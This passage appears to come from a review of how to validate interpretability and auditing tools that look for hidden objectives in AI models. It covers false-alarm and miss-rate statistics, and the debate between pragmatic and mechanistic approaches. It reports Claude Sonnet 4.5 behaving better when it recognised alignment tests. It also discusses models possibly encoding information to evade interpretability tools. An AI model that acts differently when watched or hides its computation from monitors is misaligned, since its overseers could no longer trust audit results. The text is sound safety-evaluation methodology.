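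They could check those claims by reading the input. Claims about what the model believes are harder to check. The team used the descriptions to measure how often Claude suspected it was being tested, and had a language model decide which descriptions expressed that suspicion. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with its classifications 97% of the time. This shows that the language model classified the descriptions correctly, but not that the descriptions were true of Claude.

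For that, the team changed the situation instead of the judge, for example by rewriting test scenarios to be more realistic. This should make a model less suspicious, and the measured suspicion fell. This is better evidence, but the rewriting also changed the text, so a tool that responded only to artificial-sounding prompts could have given the same result.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests the tool on auditing tasks, such as identifying whether a hint misled the model or catching a fabrication it didn't admit. Researchers can establish whether a hint misled a model by asking again without the hint, which doesn't require reading any activations. Scores on all the paper's evaluations rose early in training, but further training could lower some of the auditing scores. A developer who watched only the reconstruction score, which training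 is designed to improve, could miss that decline.

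## A standard of evidence for an interpretability tool

How much evidence a tool needs depends on what a developer wants to conclude from it. Researchers can check a finding in other ways, but the only support for a clean result, in which the tool finds no problem, is the tool's record on other models. A clean result therefore requires stronger evidence that the tool works.

### Written guidelines in the two fields

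Biologists have written general rules for this kind of testing. Weber and colleagues list ten principles and grade each by how essential it is to an excellent benchmark. They give the top grade to four: defining the purpose, choosing the methods, choosing the datasets, and choosing the main performance measures. They give reproducibility only the middle grade. That order makes sense, because people who reproduce a comparison on unsuitable data can get the same misleading result.

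They advise anyone running a neutral comparison to be about equally familiar with every method, or to invite the methods' authors to take part and report who declined. They also warn against test data that are too easy or too hard. In FlowCAP-II, a contest for software that analyses measurements of individual cells, several programs scored perfectly on two datasets and none did well on a third, so those datasets did little to separate the programs. Another of their checks is whether a method with a stated false discovery rate of 5% achieves it. An auditor needs the same check, because a tool that ranks suspicious models well can still raise far too many false alarms at the threshold its developers recommend.

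*Benchmarking and Evaluation of AI Models in Biology* (Fahsbender, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) reports the recommendations of a workshop on "virtual cells", AI models meant to simulate how cells behave. Researchers often cannot trace which data such a model was trained on, so a high score may mean that the training data included the test data. The workshop's remedies include hosting some datasets so that people can test models on them without otherwise getting access. The workshop also recommended breaking scores down by laboratory or date, validating the metrics themselves, and retiring benchmarks that no longer reflect the field.

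For interpretability, Barez and colleagues propose judging an explanation on five dimensions:

- whether its importance scores match the effects of real interventions
- how much of the behaviour it covers
- whether it stays the same when researchers change the random seed or reword the input
- whether the components it names are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour
- whether it helps people predict or repair the model

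*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes how interpretability studies can go wrong. Results may vary too much between runs. There may be no explanation of the permitted kind that fits well, or several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Researchers may also claim something they didn't measure, for example by showing that they can read a concept from a network's activations and concluding that the network computes it.

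The two fields' proposals overlap a good deal:

| Requirement | Biology | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose first | Among Weber and colleagues' four top-graded principles | First step of Barez and colleagues' protocol |
| Include simple baselines | Yes, with the best current methods | Yes, such as random directions and single neurons |
| Treat all methods equally | Same approach to tuning for each | Vary the settings of the method under study |
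| Keep test data separate | Don't develop and test on the same data; restrict access | Not a step in the protocol |
| Retire old tests | Recommended by the workshop | Not a step in the protocol |

The interpretability protocol also starts from a behaviour researchers have already chosen, so "coverage" means the share of that behaviour an explanation accounts for. An auditor needs to know what share of hidden objectives a tool would find, which none of the five dimensions measures. Barez and colleagues do recommend careful wording when a search finds nothing, such as "no deception circuit" among the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. Readers can learn from this wording where the auditors looked, but not how often a search there would have succeeded.

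### How networks differ from cells

Networks are much easier to experiment on than cells. A biologist usually destroys a cell to sequence its RNA, so can't measure the same cell again with a gene switched off. An interpretability researcher can copy a network, change one number and run both versions on the same input. *Dead Salmons* points out that null tests also take little computation. Besides randomising all the weights, researchers can randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, or use a partly trained copy. Some of these tests take no more computation than running the network once, whereas a control in a biology laboratory can take weeks.

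Interpretability lacks an established independent test. A biologist who doubts a predicted gene link can disable the gene, and most biologists will accept the result. The nearest equivalent for a network is swapping activations, but in the dispute over the "Mary and John" direction, experts agreed on the measurements and still disagreed about what a successful swap proves.

Neural networks also change faster than gene networks. *E. coli* has much the same gene network today as it did when DREAM5 used it, so old answers remain useful. AI developers replace their models within months, sometimes with ones that have a different internal design. Barez and colleagues give the example of models that send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Changing an activation in one layer can change which experts run in later layers, so a researcher can't easily separate the activation's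 own effect from that of the rerouting. Researchers therefore need to retest a tool on each new release, even if it worked on the last one.

Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Cells also behave differently in a dish than in a body, but for other reasons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, mainly because the model had become better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

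The 8% figure is an imperfect measure of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Google DeepMind notes that in this kind of work it is hard to show that a behaviour comes from removing test awareness rather than from a side effect of the steering. Steering with random vectors of the same size would be a useful control. If those raised the rate as much, the original steering might have raised it just by disrupting the model.

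Barez and colleagues also suggest that once developers use or publish an interpretability tool, capable models may learn to encode information in ways the tool can't read, for instance by spreading a computation over many components. The tool's miss rate could then rise after it has been measured. Sequencing machines don't have this problem, because sequencing bacteria doesn't select for ones that evade the machine, the way antibiotics select for resistant ones.

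### Five claims and the evidence for each

Sharkey and colleagues describe several ways to validate an explanation of part of a network. Researchers can use the explanation to predict when the part will activate or to predict unusual failures. They can build a replacement for the part by hand, as one team did for the curve detectors in an image network, or use the explanation for a practical purpose. The most demanding test is whether the explanation beats other methods on real tasks that weren't chosen to make it look good. Sharkey and colleagues found that interpretability tools had not been consistently useful in such tests.

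That list applies to explanations in general. For tools meant to find hidden objectives, the evidence in earlier sections suggests separating five claims:

| Claim about the tool | Evidence it needs | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| It recovers a built-in mechanism | Correct components in networks with known workings, and no such result on randomised copies | Whether it works on ordinary networks |
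| It finds planted behaviours | Model organisms its developers have never seen, clean models with similar training, and black-box methods given equal effort | Whether it detects the behaviour or traces of the planting |
| It finds them however people plant them | Many training recipes, behaviours of matched strength, undamaged models, and outsiders who choose the cases and score the answers | Whether unplanted behaviours look similar inside a model |
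| It finds unsuspected facts about real models | Specific predictions recorded in advance, confirmation by a measurement with different errors, and a count of failures | How much it misses |
| It would find an unplanted objective in a frontier model | A measured miss rate on behaviours that nobody planted, in equally capable models, including models that recognise tests | Whether the rate holds for the next release |

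The fourth claim does not depend on the three above it. A tool could help researchers make a dozen valuable, confirmed discoveries in real models and still miss most of what was there. The tool that describes activations in English helped researchers find the mismatched training pairs that could explain Claude's changes of language, but they can't tell from that success how many other faults the tool missed in the same model.

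The method that compares activations before and after fine-tuning has the opposite record. Its high success rate on model organisms strongly supports the second claim but does little to support the fifth, because the method needs the earlier version of the model and finds little after broad training.

Direct evidence for the fifth claim is hard to get because nobody has a list of unplanted objectives in frontier models. The best substitute may be old models with faults discovered only after release. Auditors who did not know about a fault could examine the archived model, along with other models that lack it, and report what they found. This would measure how often auditors miss behaviours that nobody planted. The measured miss rate would probably be too low, since faults that somebody eventually noticed are likely to be easier to find than those nobody has noticed. Organisers would also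 have to exclude AI auditors whose training data described the fault.

### Thirty detections in thirty models

Even a perfect score leaves a surprising amount of doubt. Suppose a tool finds the planted behaviour in all 30 of the model organisms in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the 30 results are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

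(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The test therefore can't rule out that the tool misses almost one hidden behaviour in ten. Lowering the bound on the miss rate to 1% would require a perfect score on 299 independent models.

Model organisms are rarely independent, however, because the training recipe affects how easy they are to audit. Suppose the 30 models come from three recipes, with ten models each. If a tool succeeds on one model from a recipe, it is more likely to succeed on the others. Statisticians who sample people in clusters, such as households, use a standard correction for this:

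effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models, m is the number from each recipe, and r is the correlation between results within a recipe. If r is 0.5, the effective sample size is 30 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 5.5. Replacing 30 with 5.5 in the first calculation raises the bound to about 42%.

The same calculation for other designs shows what would help. In each case the tool has a perfect score.

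| Models tested | Correlation within a recipe | Effective sample | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 recipes, 1 model each | Does not matter | 30 | 10% |
| 10 recipes, 3 models each | 0.5 | 15 | 18% |
| 3 recipes, 10 models each | 0.1 | 15.8 | 17% |
| 3 recipes, 10 models each | 0.5 | 5.5 | 42% |
| 3 recipes, 100 models each | 0.5 | 5.9 | 40% |

Training ten times as many models from the same three recipes lowers the bound by only about two percentage points, whereas spreading the original 30 models over ten recipes lowers it by more than 20 points. These figures illustrate Weber and colleagues' advice to use diverse test data. They are also a reason to report results separately for each recipe, much as Fahsbender and colleagues recommend for laboratories.

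The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and researchers can't estimate it from 30 successes because the results never vary. They would need a harder test in which the tool sometimes fails, to see whether the failures cluster by recipe. The correction is also only approximate when a tool has a perfect score. More seriously, both bounds apply only to models made by recipes like those in the test. If real hidden objectives arise differently, the true miss rate could be above 42%, and no statistical correction would reveal it.

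A tool can also get a perfect detection score by flagging every model, so the test has to include clean ones. If the tool raised no alarms on 30 independent clean models, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would again be about 10%. That is too imprecise for many uses, because when hidden objectives are rare, even a small false-alarm rate means that most alarms are false.

### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

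Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden objective, and a tool detects 80% of those models but falsely flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective, and the tool flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models. Only 80 of its 575 alarms, or about 14%, are true. If the false-alarm rate were 10%, only about 7% of alarms would be true.

The same tool looks very different when hidden objectives are more common:

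| Share of models affected | Share of alarms that are true | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 87% | 8.3% |

An alarm that is right 14% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the chance of a hidden objective from 1% to about 14%, which is enough to justify a closer look. If a second tool with the same error rates, but independent errors, also flagged the model, the chance would rise to about 72%.

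Treating a clean result as proof of safety is most dangerous when there was already good reason for suspicion. If 30% of models like this one have hidden objectives, a clean result still leaves about an 8% chance that this model has one. If the tool's miss rate is actually 42%, which a perfect score on the three-recipe test can't rule out, the chance is about 16%.

Nobody knows what share of frontier models have hidden objectives, and a developer audits only a few models a year, so in practice auditors have to estimate this number by judgement. An audit report should therefore give the tool's detection and false-alarm rates, with their uncertainty, so that readers who disagree about the starting probability can do the calculation with their own estimates.

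### Usefulness or mechanism

Researchers disagree about what a tool must do to count as successful. One view is that it should help with practical tasks. In late 2025, Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* and the Google DeepMind post explained why Nanda's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which use today's models to stand in for a goal on future ones. It first tries simple methods, such as prompting, and develops new ones only if those fail.

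Sparse autoencoders were the team's main cautionary example. The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations and how few features they used, but nobody could say what a given reconstruction error meant in practice. The team learned more by testing a specific prediction, that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data. This was mostly false. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but gave them a lower priority. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, autoencoders did not beat a steering vector derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

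Google DeepMind acknowledges that proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. *Balancing rigor and utility a review of a pragmatic vision* broadly supports the team's approach but considers this the approach's main risk, since the harder researchers optimise for a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the real goal. Model organisms are such proxies, and a tool can score well on them by detecting traces left by planting the behaviour. *Dead Salmons* adds that a test of usefulness, like any other test, needs a null and an estimate of uncertainty.

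Another objection, from a commenter on the post's Alignment Forum page, is that demanding a practical goal in advance may discourage the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. This is a reasonable argument about which research to fund, but it applies less when a developer is deciding whether to trust a finished tool, because by then the tool has a specific use.

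In *an ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025), Gao defends the more ambitious goal of recovering a network's actual mechanisms. Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working, which matters because future models may be very different from current ones.

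Gao proposes to measure progress with increasingly strict tests. One replaces a network's activations with ones predicted from the written explanations of its features, then checks whether the network still performs well. Another, called causal scrubbing, replaces activations with ones from other inputs, chosen so that the replacement should make no difference if the explanation is right. Gao wrote that every existing technique scored zero on the strictest available tests. Weaker tests do show progress. The "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small contains 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, while Gao's team explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team got these simpler circuits by training new models to be sparse, so the result doesn't yet show that anyone can find equally simple explanations in an existing model.

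A commenter on Gao's post objected that full understanding is unattainable. Being certain of even one answer about a model requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it makes the answer wrong, which means accounting for the whole model. The objection is strongest when a tool finds nothing wrong. A partial explanation can show that a hidden objective exists, but it can't rule one out in the unexplained part. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, which leaves enough unexplained for a hidden objective to go undetected.

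The practical approach also has difficulty with clean results, because a tool's record has to come from other models, whose recipes and realism are open to doubt. For now, measuring miss rates is more feasible than understanding a whole frontier model. Knowledge of mechanisms could still make those measurements more informative, for example by showing whether a planted objective works the same way as one that arose during ordinary training.

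### If there is no single right explanation

Both positions become harder to apply if a network has no single correct explanation. *Dead Salmons* holds that it has none, but that some explanations are still objectively better than others once researchers have stated their questions and standards. Several may tie for best. If the tied explanations fit perfectly, asking fewer questions can't break the tie, because it only makes it easier for other explanations to fit too.

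Some philosophers of science would break ties between explanations by preferring those with virtues such as simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, develop this approach for interpretability and argue that a good explanation compresses observations by exploiting regularities in them. *Dead Salmons* partly accepts this but gives an example in which the two simplest explanations are mirror images, so researchers can't use simplicity to choose between them.

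How much a tie matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues cite the dispute over swapped activations, in which the method's developers replied that researchers could still use its explanations to predict and control the model. That may be enough for someone who only wants to steer a model.

For an audit, it is safer to score a tool on how well it predicts a model's behaviour than on whether its circuit matches a preferred diagram. If two explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere, the auditor doesn't have to choose between them. But suppose a model refuses to sabotage code, and one explanation implies that it always refuses while another implies that it refuses only when it suspects a test. The auditor then needs an experiment for which the two predict different results, such as making the same request in a setting with no sign of a test.
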